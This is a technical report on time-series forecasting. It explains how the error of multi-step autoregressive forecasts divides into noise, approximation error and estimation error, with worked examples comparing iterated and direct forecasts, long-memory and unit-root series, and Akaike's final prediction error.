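# Approximation error and estimation error in multi-step autoregressive forecasts

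## The three parts of a multi-step forecast error

An autoregressive model predicts a series of measurements, such as yearly sunspot counts or hourly electricity demand, from the series' recent values. Udny Yule proposed one in 1927 for sunspots, whose numbers rise and fall over roughly eleven years. *Autoregressive Models*, a chapter of an online textbook on time series, gives Yule's model as a weighted sum of the two previous years' counts, plus a constant and a random shock. Economists and engineers fit such models to many kinds of data and often need forecasts several steps ahead.

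A multi-step autoregressive forecast can be wrong for three reasons. The future depends partly on events that have not happened yet and that no forecaster could predict, the model may be too simple for the series, and its coefficients are estimated from limited data. Mean squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, splits into noise, approximation error and estimation error, which correspond to these three causes in order. Separating these errors helps forecasters decide whether to apply a one-step model repeatedly or fit a separate model for each horizon, how many past values to use as inputs, and how much history to fit the model on.

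### Fitting an autoregression

Write $y_t$ for the value of the series at time $t$, measured from the series' mean so that the model needs no constant. An autoregression of order $p$ multiplies each of the last $p$ values by a number of its own, adds up the products and then adds a shock:

$$y_t = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \phi_j\,y_{t-j} + \varepsilon_t .$$

The order is the number of past values, or lags, used as inputs. The coefficients are $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_p$. The last term, $\varepsilon_t$, is the innovation, a random shock with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ that is independent of everything before it. For a single series, the model dimension (the number of coefficients to estimate) equals the order.

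The theory assumes a stationary series. *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an OTexts forecasting textbook, defines this as a series whose statistical properties do not depend on when it is observed. A series with a trend or seasonal pattern is therefore not stationary. A first-order autoregression is stationary when its coefficient $\phi$ lies strictly between −1 and 1. The autocorrelation at lag $k$, which is the correlation between values $k$ periods apart, then equals $\phi^k$ and decays geometrically. With a coefficient of 0.9, it is 0.9 at one period, 0.81 at two and about 0.35 at ten.

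In practice the coefficients are unknown, and the common way to estimate them is least squares. Take $n$ observations, try some set of coefficients, predict each observation from the $p$ before it, square the errors and add them up. The least-squares estimates are the coefficients that make this sum smallest. With one lag the answer is a ratio,

$$\hat\phi = \frac{\sum y_t\,y_{t-1}}{\sum y_{t-1}^2},$$

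and as $n$ grows it converges to the lag-one autocorrelation of the series. That happens whether or not a first-order autoregression generated the data. The values to which the estimates converge are the limiting coefficients, and they exist even when the model is wrong.

Mean squared error is the squared difference between outcome and forecast, averaged over all the ways the series could have turned out. The forecast that minimizes it is the conditional mean, which is the average of the future value given everything in the past. A model is misspecified if no choice of coefficients can reproduce that forecast.

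### Iterated and direct forecasts

Suppose the forecaster stands at time $t$ and wants $y_{t+h}$, where $h$ is the horizon. An iterated forecast uses the one-step model again and again, putting each prediction in the place of the value it predicts. With two lags and fitted coefficients $b_1$ and $b_2$, the steps are

$$\hat y_{t+1} = b_1 y_t + b_2 y_{t-1},$$

$$\hat y_{t+2} = b_2\,y_t + b_1\,\hat y_{t+1}.$$

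Substituting the first line into the second gives another weighted sum of $y_t$ and $y_{t-1}$, but the weights are now nonlinear functions of the fitted coefficients. The weight on $y_t$ is $b_1^2+b_2$, and the weight on $y_{t-1}$ is $b_1b_2$. With one lag, the only weight is $b_1^2$ on $y_t$.

A direct forecast comes from a separate regression of the series on its values two or more periods earlier. For two steps ahead,

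$$\hat y_{t+2} = c_1 y_t + c_2 y_{t-1},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ minimise the sum of squared two-step errors in the sample. Each horizon needs its own regression, and long horizons leave slightly fewer pairs of inputs and outcomes to fit on: $n-p-h+1$ of them. Other names for the iterated forecast are "plug-in" and, in Ben Taieb and Atiya, in *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting*, "recursive".

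If the series is an autoregression of order $p$ with known coefficients, the two methods give identical forecasts, as *Autoregressive Models* proves by induction on the horizon. The forecasts differ when the coefficients are estimated. According to *Selecting optimal multistep predictors for autoregressive processes of unknown order*, Ing showed in 2003 that the iterated forecast performs better when the model has at least as many lags as the true process.

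### Adding and subtracting two forecasts

Three forecasts of $y_{t+h}$ enter the derivation. Let $\mu$ be the best possible forecast given the whole past. Let $f^*$ be the forecast the model would give with its limiting coefficients, that is, with unlimited data, and let $\hat f$ be the forecast it gives with the coefficients estimated from $n$ observations. Adding and subtracting $\mu$ and $f^*$ leaves the forecast error unchanged but breaks it into three gaps:

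$$y_{t+h} - \hat f \;=\; \underbrace{(y_{t+h}-\mu)}_{e} \;+\; \underbrace{(\mu - f^*)}_{a} \;+\; \underbrace{(f^* - \hat f)}_{d}.$$

Squaring and averaging gives

$$E(y_{t+h}-\hat f)^2 = E[e^2] + E[a^2] + E[d^2] + 2E[ea] + 2E[ed] + 2E[ad].$$

Here $E[e^2]$ is the noise and $E[a^2]$ is the approximation error. The remaining square, $E[d^2]$, is the mean squared difference between the estimated forecast and its large-sample limit. If the cross terms vanish, it equals the estimation error, which is the extra mean squared error from fitting on a finite sample.

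The standard assumption is that the coefficients are estimated from a separate stretch of data, independent of the values around the forecast origin. The cross term $E[ea]$ is zero even without this assumption, because $e$ has mean zero given any past and $a$ depends only on the past. The term $E[ed]$ is zero for the same reason, since the estimation data contain no information about shocks after time $t$.

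That leaves $E[ad]$. Collect the $p$ inputs at the forecast origin in a vector $x$, and write the weights on them as $\beta^*$ in the limit and $\hat\beta$ in the sample, so that $d = (\beta^*-\hat\beta)^\top x$. Because the estimates are independent of the inputs, the average factors:

$$E[ad] = \big(\beta^* - E[\hat\beta]\big)^\top E[x\,a].$$

For a direct forecast the last factor is zero. The limiting weights minimise the mean squared error at horizon $h$, so the error they leave must be uncorrelated with every input; otherwise a small change in some input's weight would reduce the mean squared error further. Geometrically, $f^*$ is the projection of $y_{t+h}$ onto the space of all weighted sums of the inputs, and the remaining error is orthogonal to that space. The cross term therefore vanishes for every sample size, even if the estimates are biased. *Negative Moment Bounds for Sample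 Autocovariance Matrices of Stationary Processes* (Huang, Ing and Yu, 2023) uses the same orthogonality to set up its analysis of direct forecasts.

The limiting coefficients of an iterated forecast, however, minimise the one-step error, so its $h$-step error can be correlated with the inputs unless the model is correct. The other factor, $\beta^*-E[\hat\beta]$, is typically of order $1/n$, because the estimates are slightly biased and because the average of a nonlinear function such as $b_1^2$ differs from the function of the average. A term of order $1/n$ can therefore remain.

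The cross term $2E[ad]$ can even outweigh $E[d^2]$. Suppose a forecaster fits one lag to the series $y_t = 0.5\,y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$, with unit innovation variance, and iterates to two steps. Neighbouring values are uncorrelated, so the limiting coefficient and forecast are both zero, although the best forecast is $0.5\,y_t$. Noise contributes 1 to the total error and approximation error contributes 1/3. In a finite sample, $\hat\phi$ varies around zero with variance of about $3/n$. The iterated weight $\hat\phi^2$ cannot be negative, so this variation tends to move the forecast towards the best one. The cross term is about $-4/n$, while $E[d^2]$ is only of order $1/n^2$. With 100 observations the total error is about 1.30, compared with 1.33 with unlimited data.

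More often the cross term is small relative to $E[d^2]$. If each value of the series is the current shock plus half the previous shock, and the forecaster again iterates a one-lag model to two steps, $E[d^2]$ is about $0.50/n$ and the cross term adds $0.07/n$. The cross term disappears as the sample grows, so it belongs with estimation error. For a misspecified iterated forecast, estimation error is therefore $E[d^2]+2E[ad]$, which can be negative, as it is for the series with the two-period lag.

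The independence assumption is mostly a convenience. Grigoryeva and Ortega (2012), in *Finite sample forecasting with estimated temporally aggregated linear processes*, observe that earlier work on the combined error had always made it. But a forecaster with only one series fits the coefficients on that series and then forecasts from its latest values. Huang and colleagues study this case, which they call "same-realization" prediction, for direct least squares with a fixed number of lags. The excess over the large-sample error, multiplied by $n$, still converges to a finite limit. For a correct one-step model with constant innovation variance, the limit is the number of lags times that variance.

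If the model is misspecified, the limit differs from the one independent data would give. Their formula sums covariances between products of inputs and forecast errors at most $h-1$ periods apart, whereas under independence it would include all distances. The difference is the cross term $2E[ad]$, to first order in $1/n$. So when a misspecified model is fitted to a series and then used to forecast it, even the direct forecast can have a cross term of order $1/n$, and the three-part sum is then an approximation.

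The split also depends on the benchmark in the middle. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, measure approximation error from the best forecast in the family of models. They conclude that linear iterated and direct forecasts have equal approximation error, because every pair of two-step weights can be produced by some pair $b_1, b_2$. But one-step least squares need not converge to that pair. In the series with the two-period lag, iterating a coefficient of 0.71 would give the ideal weight of 0.5, but the one-step fit converges to zero. With a single lag, the equality can fail even under their definition, because $b_1^2$ cannot equal a negative two-step weight. Measuring approximation error from the large-sample limit counts the loss that a forecaster who iterates a least-squares fit would suffer.

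### How large the noise is

The noise does not depend on the fitted model at all. To calculate it, rewrite the series as a sum of past shocks. For a first-order autoregression, replacing $y_{t-1}$ by $\phi y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_{t-1}$, and repeating, gives

$$y_t = \varepsilon_t + \phi\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \phi^2 \varepsilon_{t-2} + \dots$$

Any stationary autoregression has such a form, $y_t=\sum_{i\ge 0}\psi_i\varepsilon_{t-i}$ with $\psi_0=1$, and the $\psi_i$ are its moving-average weights. At time $t$ the shocks up to $t$ have already happened, and their effect on $y_{t+h}$ is predictable. The $h$ shocks still to come are not. They are independent of one another, so their variances add:

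$$\text{noise at horizon } h = \sigma^2\left(\psi_0^2+\psi_1^2+\dots+\psi_{h-1}^2\right).$$

Grigoryeva and Ortega call this quantity the characteristic error. They add that if the shocks are uncorrelated but not independent, the formula gives the error of the best linear forecast, and a nonlinear one might do better.

For a first-order autoregression $\psi_i=\phi^i$, and the sum equals $\sigma^2(1-\phi^{2h})/(1-\phi^2)$. A coefficient of 0.9 and unit innovation variance give these values:

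| Horizon | Weight on the latest value | Noise | Noise as a share of the series' variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.81 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 2.47 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 3.43 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 4.62 | 88% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 5.19 | 99% |
| Limit | 0 | 5.26 | 100% |

The noise variance nearly doubles from one step to two because the error now includes the second shock plus 0.9 times the first. Each further step adds less. The noise variance approaches $1/(1-0.81)\approx 5.26$, which is the variance of the series and so the mean squared error of always forecasting the mean. At twenty steps, even a forecaster who knows the true coefficient does only slightly better than forecasting the mean.

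Standard prediction intervals for these models reflect only this part of the error. According to OTexts, they tend to be too narrow because they leave out uncertainty in the coefficients and the choice of order.

### Why this is not bias and variance

Another split of mean squared error, familiar from machine learning, is into noise, squared bias and variance. It also has three parts, and people often treat the two splits as the same, but they use different middle forecasts. Bias and variance use the average of $\hat f$ over all possible samples of size $n$, while approximation and estimation error use the limit $f^*$.

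Ben Taieb and Atiya write the bias of a multi-step forecast as the sum of two gaps, $A=\mu-f^*$ for the limits of the model and $B=f^*-E[\hat f]$ for the systematic effect of a finite sample, where the expectation is over samples. Squaring the sum gives $A^2+2AB+B^2$. The average of $A^2$ is the approximation error. The averages of the cross term $2AB$ and of $B^2$, together with the variance, make up the estimation error. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, prove more generally, for a broad class of loss functions, that approximation error is one component of bias and that estimation error contributes to both bias and variance.

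They also say that the two splits coincide numerically for ordinary least squares, on the ground that its coefficients are unbiased. For autoregressions that ground fails. The error in a fitted first-order coefficient is

$$\hat\phi-\phi=\frac{\sum y_{t-1}\varepsilon_t}{\sum y_{t-1}^2}.$$

The numerator averages zero, but each shock also affects later values of the series, and therefore the denominator. When $\phi$ is positive, a shock that raises the estimate tends to make the later squares larger, which reduces the shock's own effect. A shock that lowers the estimate is not reduced in this way, so the estimate is too low on average. *Estimation Bias in the First-Order Autoregressive Model* (2009) describes the bias as a pull towards zero that is strongest near the boundary of stationarity.

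Without an intercept, the bias in the estimated coefficient is roughly $-2\phi/n$. Simulations in *Empirical bias-reducing adjustments to estimating functions* (2020) agree well with this approximation. For a true coefficient of 0.9, the average error was −0.037 with 50 observations and −0.019 with 100, compared with the predicted −0.036 and −0.018. Estimating the mean as well about doubles the bias. For that case, *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (2020) gives the approximation $-(1+3\phi)/n$, which is −0.074 for the same coefficient and 50 observations, but describes a linear correction of this kind as too inaccurate for small samples.

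In that simulated case the model is correct, so the approximation error is zero at every sample size, but the estimate of $\phi$ is still biased. For one-step forecasts with independent estimation data, this bias contributes $5.26\times 0.037^2\approx 0.007$ to the mean squared error at 50 observations. The variance of the estimate, which is $(1-\phi^2)/n$ by the large-sample formula, contributes about 0.020. Roughly a quarter of the estimation error is therefore bias, and someone who took that bias as a sign that the model was too simple would add lags when the problem is too little data. The share falls to about 6% at 400 observations, because squared bias shrinks like $1/n^2$ and variance like $1/n$.

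## Approximation error and its change with order and horizon

A one-lag model has no approximation error if the series is a first-order autoregression. But if the forecaster measures such a series imprecisely, the best forecast depends on every past measurement, so any model with finitely many lags is misspecified. The size of its approximation error depends on how many lags it has, how far ahead it forecasts and whether it iterates one-step forecasts.

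### A series that needs infinitely many lags

Suppose a signal $s_t$ follows a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.9, and the forecaster observes it with measurement error:

$$s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad y_t = s_t + v_t .$$

The shocks $u_t$ and the measurement errors $v_t$ are normally distributed and independent. The signal and the measurement error each have variance 0.5, so the observed series has variance 1. This report uses "noise" for the error of the best possible forecast, not for $v_t$.

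Half the variance of the latest observation is measurement error, which makes it a poor guide to the signal. Earlier observations help because they contain different measurement errors, which partly average out. The Kalman filter, a standard recursive method for estimating a hidden signal, gives the best weights. Let $P$ be the mean squared error of the best forecast of the next signal value. Seeing the next observation reduces this error to $0.5P/(P+0.5)$. Moving forward one period multiplies it by $0.9^2$ and adds the variance of $u_t$, which is $0.5\times(1-0.81)=0.095$. After a long run of observations $P$ stops changing, so

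$$P = 0.81\,\frac{0.5\,P}{P+0.5} + 0.095 .$$

This simplifies to $P^2=0.0475$, or $P\approx 0.218$. The observation to be forecast also has measurement error with variance 0.5, so the noise at one step is $0.218+0.5=0.718$.

The filter moves its estimate of the signal a fraction $P/(P+0.5)\approx 0.304$ of the way towards each new observation. If $m_t$ is the forecast of $y_t$ made one period earlier, then

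$$m_{t+1} = 0.9\,\big[m_t + 0.304\,(y_t-m_t)\big] = 0.273\,y_t + 0.627\,m_t .$$

Repeatedly substituting the formula for $m_t$ into itself gives an infinite sequence of weights, 0.273, 0.171, 0.107, 0.067 and so on, each 0.627 times the one before.

Many other stationary series have an infinite autoregression of this kind,

$$y_{t+1} = \sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\pi_j\,y_{t+1-j} + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

and a model of order $p$ has to approximate it with $p$ coefficients. Call the limiting values of those coefficients $\pi_j^{(p)}$, and set them to zero for every lag beyond $p$. Ing and Wei (2005), in *Order selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes*, write the gap between the best one-step forecast and the model's limit as

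$$a=\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\big(\pi_j-\pi_j^{(p)}\big)\,y_{t+1-j},$$

and the approximation error is the mean square of this sum. *Prediction of long memory processes on same-realisation* (2007) uses the same decomposition.

The sum includes the retained lags as well as the omitted ones, because least squares adjusts the retained coefficients. Recent observations are correlated with the omitted ones, so this adjustment partly compensates for the omission. In the signal example, the one-lag fit converges to the lag-one autocorrelation, 0.45, although the best forecast puts a weight of only 0.273 on the latest value. The fit's mean squared error is $1-0.45^2=0.798$, which exceeds the noise by 0.080. Cutting off the infinite sum and keeping the weight of 0.273 would give an approximation error of 0.111.

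### How quickly more lags reduce the error

Adding a lag cannot increase the one-step approximation error, because the new lag's coefficient can be set to zero. Adding lag $k$ multiplies the one-step mean squared error by $1-\alpha_k^2$, where $\alpha_k$ is the partial autocorrelation, the correlation between two values $k$ periods apart after removing the influence of the values between them. The approximation error of a model of order $p$ is therefore the total reduction in mean squared error from adding all the lags beyond $p$.

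In the signal example, these reductions shrink geometrically. The one-step approximation error is 0.080 with one lag, 0.028 with two and 0.011 with three, and each further lag removes about 61% of the remaining error. This rate follows from the filter, whose omitted weights shrink by a factor of 0.627 per lag, so their squares shrink by a factor of $0.627^2\approx 0.39$.

The observed series in this example is an autoregressive moving-average process, or ARMA process, meaning an autoregression that also includes weighted past shocks:

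$$y_t = 0.9\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t - 0.627\,\varepsilon_{t-1}.$$

Ing and Wei state that the omitted coefficients decay geometrically for every stationary ARMA process with a moving-average part, provided the forecaster can recover the process's shocks from its past values. Geometric decay can still be slow. If measurement error made up nearly all the variance of the series, the best forecast would average over a much longer past, and each extra lag would remove only about 19% of the remaining error.

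Long-memory series behave differently. Godet (2007), in *Linear Prediction of Long-Memory Processes*, defines them as series whose autocovariances fall so slowly that their absolute values have an infinite sum, and names economics, geophysics, hydrology and telecommunications traffic as fields where they arise. The usual models have a parameter $d$ between 0 and 1/2, with larger values for stronger memory. According to *AR and MA representation of partial autocorrelation functions, with applications*, the autoregressive coefficients of such a model shrink like $j^{-(1+d)}$ and its partial autocorrelations like $d/k$. The reductions from lags beyond $p$ then add up to roughly

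$$\sigma^2\sum_{k>p}\frac{d^2}{k^2}\approx\frac{\sigma^2 d^2}{p}.$$

Inoue proved this rate for ARMA processes with long memory added, and *Asymptotic behavior of the prediction error for stationary sequences* (2022) reproduces the theorem. Reducing the approximation error tenfold requires ten times as many lags, whereas in the signal example it requires only two or three more. Fractional noise is the simplest long-memory series. With $d=0.4$, its approximation error is 1.6% of the innovation variance at ten lags and 0.16% at a hundred. In the signal example, the error at ten lags is 0.002%.

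Refitting the coefficients matters more when memory is long. Godet compares a least-squares fit on $p$ lags with an infinite autoregression cut off after $p$ lags. Both errors fall like $1/p$, but for fractional noise with memory parameter $d$, refitting reduced the cut-off error by as much as half at some values of $d$ above 0.3 with more than 20 lags. As $d$ approaches 1/2, the constant multiplying $1/p$ grows without bound for the cut-off model, while for the refitted model it is $d^2$, which stays below 1/4.

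### The extra error from iterating

For horizons beyond one step, write $\gamma_0$ for the variance of the series and $\rho_h$ for its autocorrelation at lag $h$. Any one-lag forecast of $y_{t+h}$ has the form $b\,y_t$, and its mean squared error is

$$E(y_{t+h}-b\,y_t)^2=\gamma_0\,(1-2b\rho_h+b^2)=\gamma_0\,(1-\rho_h^2)+\gamma_0\,(b-\rho_h)^2 .$$

The direct forecast converges to the weight that minimises this expression, $b=\rho_h$. The iterated forecast converges to $b=\rho_1^h$, because its one-step coefficient converges to $\rho_1$ and the forecaster applies it $h$ times. The noise is the same for both, so the iterated forecast's extra approximation error is

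$$\gamma_0\,\big(\rho_h-\rho_1^{\,h}\big)^2 .$$

The extra error is never negative, and it is zero for a first-order autoregression, where $\rho_h=\rho_1^h$. For the earlier series with the two-period lag, it is 1/3 at two steps, as already found. With more than one lag, the extra error is the variance of the difference between the two limiting forecasts.

In the signal example the measurement errors are independent, so only the signal contributes to the autocorrelations:

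$$\rho_h=0.5\times0.9^h .$$

The direct weight therefore shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with each step. The best possible forecast shrinks at the same rate, because after the first step the forecaster can only let the estimated signal decay. The gap between the two forecasts also shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, and its square by a factor of 0.81, so the direct approximation error is $0.0796\times0.81^{h-1}$.

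The noise is the variance of the series minus the variance of the best forecast. At one step the best forecast has variance $1-0.718=0.282$, so the noise at horizon $h$ is $1-0.282\times0.81^{h-1}$. For the iterated forecast at three steps, the two weights are $\rho_3=0.3645$ and $\rho_1^3=0.0911$, and the square of their difference is 0.075. The same calculation at other horizons gives:

| Horizon | Direct weight | Iterated weight | Noise | Direct approximation error | Extra from iterating | Iterated approximation error |
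|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.718 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.203 | 0.772 | 0.064 | 0.041 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.365 | 0.091 | 0.815 | 0.052 | 0.075 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.328 | 0.041 | 0.850 | 0.042 | 0.082 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.018 | 0.879 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.174 | 0.000 | 0.958 | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.042 |
| 20 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.995 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

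The iterated approximation error rises until the third step and then falls. Measurement error lowers the correlation between neighbouring observations to 0.45, so the model fitted one step ahead implies rapid decay. Its iterated forecast moves about halfway to the mean at every step, while the signal loses only a tenth. By the fifth step the iterated forecast is almost the mean. It removes about 1% of the variance of the series, compared with 9% for the direct forecast and 12% for the best possible one. The approximation error falls at later steps because less of the series is predictable.

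A one-step fit can also make a series look too persistent. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two hidden components, each with coefficient 0.9. The second feeds into the first, and the forecaster observes only the first, with measurement error. The one-step coefficient converges to 0.99. At twenty steps the iterated weight is 0.80, although the autocorrelation has dropped to 0.37. By the mean squared error formula, a positive weight does worse than forecasting the mean whenever it exceeds $2\rho_h$. Here the iterated forecast's mean squared error is about 5% above the variance of the series at twenty steps and about 31% above it at forty.

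These losses come from the coefficients. McElroy (2015) proves in *When are Direct Multi-step and Iterative Forecasts Identical?* that the direct and iterative methods give the same forecasts for ARMA models too, if both use the whole past and the same parameters.

### Order and horizon together

Whether the direct error declines smoothly with the horizon, as it does in the table, depends on the series. In the series $y_t=0.5\,y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t$, the best forecast two or four steps ahead is a multiple of the latest value, but one or three steps ahead it is a multiple of the value before it. The approximation error of a one-lag direct forecast is therefore 1/3, 0, 1/12 and 0 at the first four horizons.

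A direct forecast may also need fewer lags at a long horizon than at a short one. Ing, Lin and Yu (2009), in *Toward optimal multistep forecasts in non-stationary autoregressions*, consider the third-order autoregression

$$y_{t+1}=0.9\,y_t-0.81\,y_{t-1}+0.91\,y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Substituting the equation into itself to get from one step to three makes one of the three coefficients cancel:

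$$y_{t+3}=0.181\,y_t+0.819\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_{t+3}+0.9\,\varepsilon_{t+2}.$$

A two-lag model is thus misspecified one step ahead but has no approximation error as a direct forecast three steps ahead. Bhansali's *Asymptotically efficient autoregressive model selection for multistep prediction* accordingly studies a direct method that selects a separate order for each horizon.

At any fixed horizon, an extra lag cannot increase the approximation error of a direct forecast, but it can increase that of an iterated forecast. This happens, for example, when each value of a series is the current shock plus half the shock from two periods before, and the shocks have unit variance. Values up to time $t$ do not help predict $y_{t+3}$, so the best three-step forecast is the mean, which is zero. A one-lag model gives this forecast because neighbouring values are uncorrelated and its coefficient converges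 to zero. A two-lag model converges to coefficients of 0 and 0.4, which improves the one-step forecast, but its iterated three-step forecast is $0.4^2\,y_{t-1}=0.16\,y_{t-1}$. The variance of the series is 1.25, so the second lag raises the three-step approximation error from zero to $0.16^2\times1.25=0.032$.

### Why the error vanishes at long horizons

In a stationary series whose future becomes unpredictable in the long run, the approximation errors of direct and iterated forecasts both tend to zero as the horizon grows. The best forecast approaches the mean, so its variance tends to zero. A direct forecast with zero weights predicts the mean, so the approximation error with the best weights cannot exceed that variance. The limiting one-step coefficients describe a stationary model, so the iterated forecast also approaches the mean.

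*Forecasting unstable processes* (2006) reports simulations of a third-order autoregression whose slowest component decays by 5% per period. Two-lag iterated forecasts had a root mean squared error 2.9% higher than three-lag forecasts at one step and 3.9% higher at fifteen steps. At sixty steps there was no difference. These percentages also include estimation error, since each fit used between 300 and 399 observations.

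With long memory, approximation errors may take a very long time to vanish. Godet shows that the variance of the best forecast falls geometrically with the horizon for ARMA processes, but roughly like $h^{2d-1}$ for long-memory ones. With $d=0.4$, the horizon must grow 32-fold for this variance to halve. A one-lag direct forecast accounts for a shrinking share of it, because the squared autocorrelation falls faster, like $h^{4d-2}$. For fractional noise with $d=0.4$ and unit innovation variance, the approximation error of the one-lag direct forecast rises from 0.15 at one step to about 0.28 at twenty, and is still about 0.20 at a thousand.

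To keep the approximation error small relative to the predictable variance, the number of lags must grow faster than the horizon. For an infinite autoregression cut off after $p$ lags, Godet finds that the approximation error at horizon $h$ grows at most roughly like $h^{2d}/p$. Dividing this by the predictable variance, $h^{2d-1}$, gives $h/p$.

### Unit roots and omitted trends

A series with a unit root has no fixed mean to return to. The simplest example is the random walk, $y_t=y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, in which every shock has a permanent effect. More generally, the changes $w_t=y_t-y_{t-1}$ may be stationary and partly predictable while the level wanders. For such series Ing and colleagues give the noise as

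$$\sigma^2\left(b_0^2+b_1^2+\dots+b_{h-1}^2\right),$$

where $b_j$ is the sum of the moving-average weights of the changes up to lag $j$. These sums generally do not die out, so the noise keeps growing. For the random walk every $b_j$ is 1 and the noise is $h\sigma^2$.

Approximation error need not vanish either, because errors in forecasting the changes accumulate in the level. Suppose the changes follow a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.5 and unit innovation variance, but the forecaster predicts no change. The forecast misses half of the latest change in the next period, a quarter in the one after, and so on. After $h$ periods the total missed is $(1-0.5^h)\,w_t$, and since the changes have variance 4/3 the approximation error is

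$$\tfrac{4}{3}\,(1-0.5^h)^2 .$$

The approximation error rises from 0.33 at one step to 0.75 at two, and approaches 1.33. The noise is 1 at one step and 3.25 at two, and then grows by between 3 and 4 per step. The approximation error therefore becomes a small part of the total error at long horizons, although it never shrinks.

The opposite mistake is to impose a unit root on a stationary series. A no-change forecast then has mean squared error $2\gamma_0(1-\rho_h)$, which approaches twice the variance of the series as the horizon grows. Half of that limit is noise and half is approximation error. In *Forecasting unstable processes*, imposing a unit root on the series whose slowest component decays by 5% per period raised the root mean squared error by 0.9% at one step, 9% at ten and 46% at sixty. For a series whose components all decay by half each period, the increases were 5%, 41% and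 55%.

Omitting a trend can do more damage, because the resulting error may grow without limit. Suppose a random walk drifts upwards by $\beta$ per period and the forecaster predicts no change. At horizon $h$ the forecast is too low by $\beta h$ on average, so the approximation error is $\beta^2h^2$, while the noise variance grows only in proportion to $h$. With a drift of 0.1 and unit innovation variance, the approximation error is 1% of the noise variance at one step, 10% at ten steps and 100% at a hundred steps.

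An intercept can prevent this growth. If a series fluctuates around a straight line and the forecaster fits one lag and an intercept, the trend dominates the regression, so the lag coefficient converges to one and the intercept to the slope of the line. The forecast then changes at the right rate, but it starts from the latest value and never returns to the line. As the horizon grows, its approximation error approaches the variance of the fluctuations around the trend, as it does for a no-change forecast of a stationary series.

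## Estimation error at one step and its growth with model dimension

Adding a lag never increases the one-step approximation error, but it adds a coefficient to estimate. In a correctly specified autoregression with known mean, estimating each coefficient adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the one-step mean squared error, whatever the coefficient's true value. The estimation error of an order-$p$ model is therefore about $p\sigma^2/n$.

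### Where the rule comes from

Let $x_t$ hold the $p$ values up to time $t$, so that $y_{t+1}=\beta^\top x_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}$. The least-squares estimates then differ from the true coefficients by

$$\hat\beta-\beta=\Big(\sum x_t x_t^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum x_t\,\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

In a long sample, $\sum x_t x_t^\top$ is close to $n\Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The sum $\sum x_t\varepsilon_{t+1}$ has mean zero and covariance matrix $n\sigma^2\Gamma$, because each shock is independent of everything before it and products from different periods are therefore uncorrelated. Together these give

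$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\beta)\approx(n\Gamma)^{-1}\,n\sigma^2\Gamma\,(n\Gamma)^{-1}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\Gamma^{-1}.$$

Now forecast from inputs $x$ that are independent of the estimates. The estimation error is

$$E\big[(\hat\beta-\beta)^\top x\big]^2\approx\operatorname{tr}\Big(\Gamma\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Gamma^{-1}\Big)=\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The covariance matrix of the inputs cancels out of the one-step estimation error. If the inputs hardly vary in some direction, the data determine the corresponding combination of coefficients poorly, but an error in that combination hardly changes the forecast. With one lag, unit innovation variance and a coefficient of 0.9, the coefficient estimate has variance $0.19/n$ and the input has variance 5.26, so their product is $1/n$. With a coefficient of 0.1, the variances are $0.99/n$ and 1.01, and their product is again $1/n$.

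The rule leaves out terms that shrink faster than $1/n$, such as the squared bias of the estimates.

### Akaike's final prediction error

To use the rule, a forecaster needs an estimate of $\sigma^2$. The mean squared residual $\hat\sigma^2$ is too small, because least squares fits part of the shocks along with the predictable part of the series. With $p$ coefficients it absorbs a share $p/n$ of the shock variance on average, so $\hat\sigma^2$ averages about $\sigma^2(1-p/n)$. Dividing by $1-p/n$ corrects this, and multiplying by $1+p/n$ adds the estimation error:

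$$\text{FPE}=\frac{1+p/n}{1-p/n}\,\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n+p}{n-p}\,\hat\sigma^2 .$$

With ten lags, 100 observations and unit innovation variance, the mean squared residual averages 0.90, while the mean squared error on new data is about 1.10, or 1.22 times as large.

Akaike (1969), in *Fitting Autoregressive Models for Prediction*, proposed using the final prediction error (FPE) to choose the order. He also estimated the mean, so his formulas have $p+1$ in place of $p$. If the model has too few lags, the factor multiplies its large-sample error, which includes the approximation error. Akaike tried the method on three real series of 511, 511 and 524 observations and obtained orders of 15, 13 and 5. By his formula, estimation added about 3.1%, 2.7% and 1.1% to their one-step errors.

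### Forecasting the fitted series or an independent copy

Akaike defined the final prediction error for forecasts of an independent series with the same covariances as the fitted one. For a correct stationary model, forecasting the fitted series itself gives the same estimation error to order $1/n$, because the next shock is independent of the whole sample and the latest $p$ values have little influence on estimates that depend on all $n$ observations.

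Ing and Wei prove a more general result for series that need infinitely many lags. For forecasts of the same series and of an independent copy alike, the one-step error in excess of the noise is approximately

$$\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{n}+\text{approximation error}.$$

The approximation holds uniformly over all orders up to a limit that grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. In the earlier example of a signal observed with measurement error, the noise is 0.718, so with 100 observations each lag adds about 0.007 to the estimation error. The third lag reduces the approximation error by 0.017, so it is worth adding.

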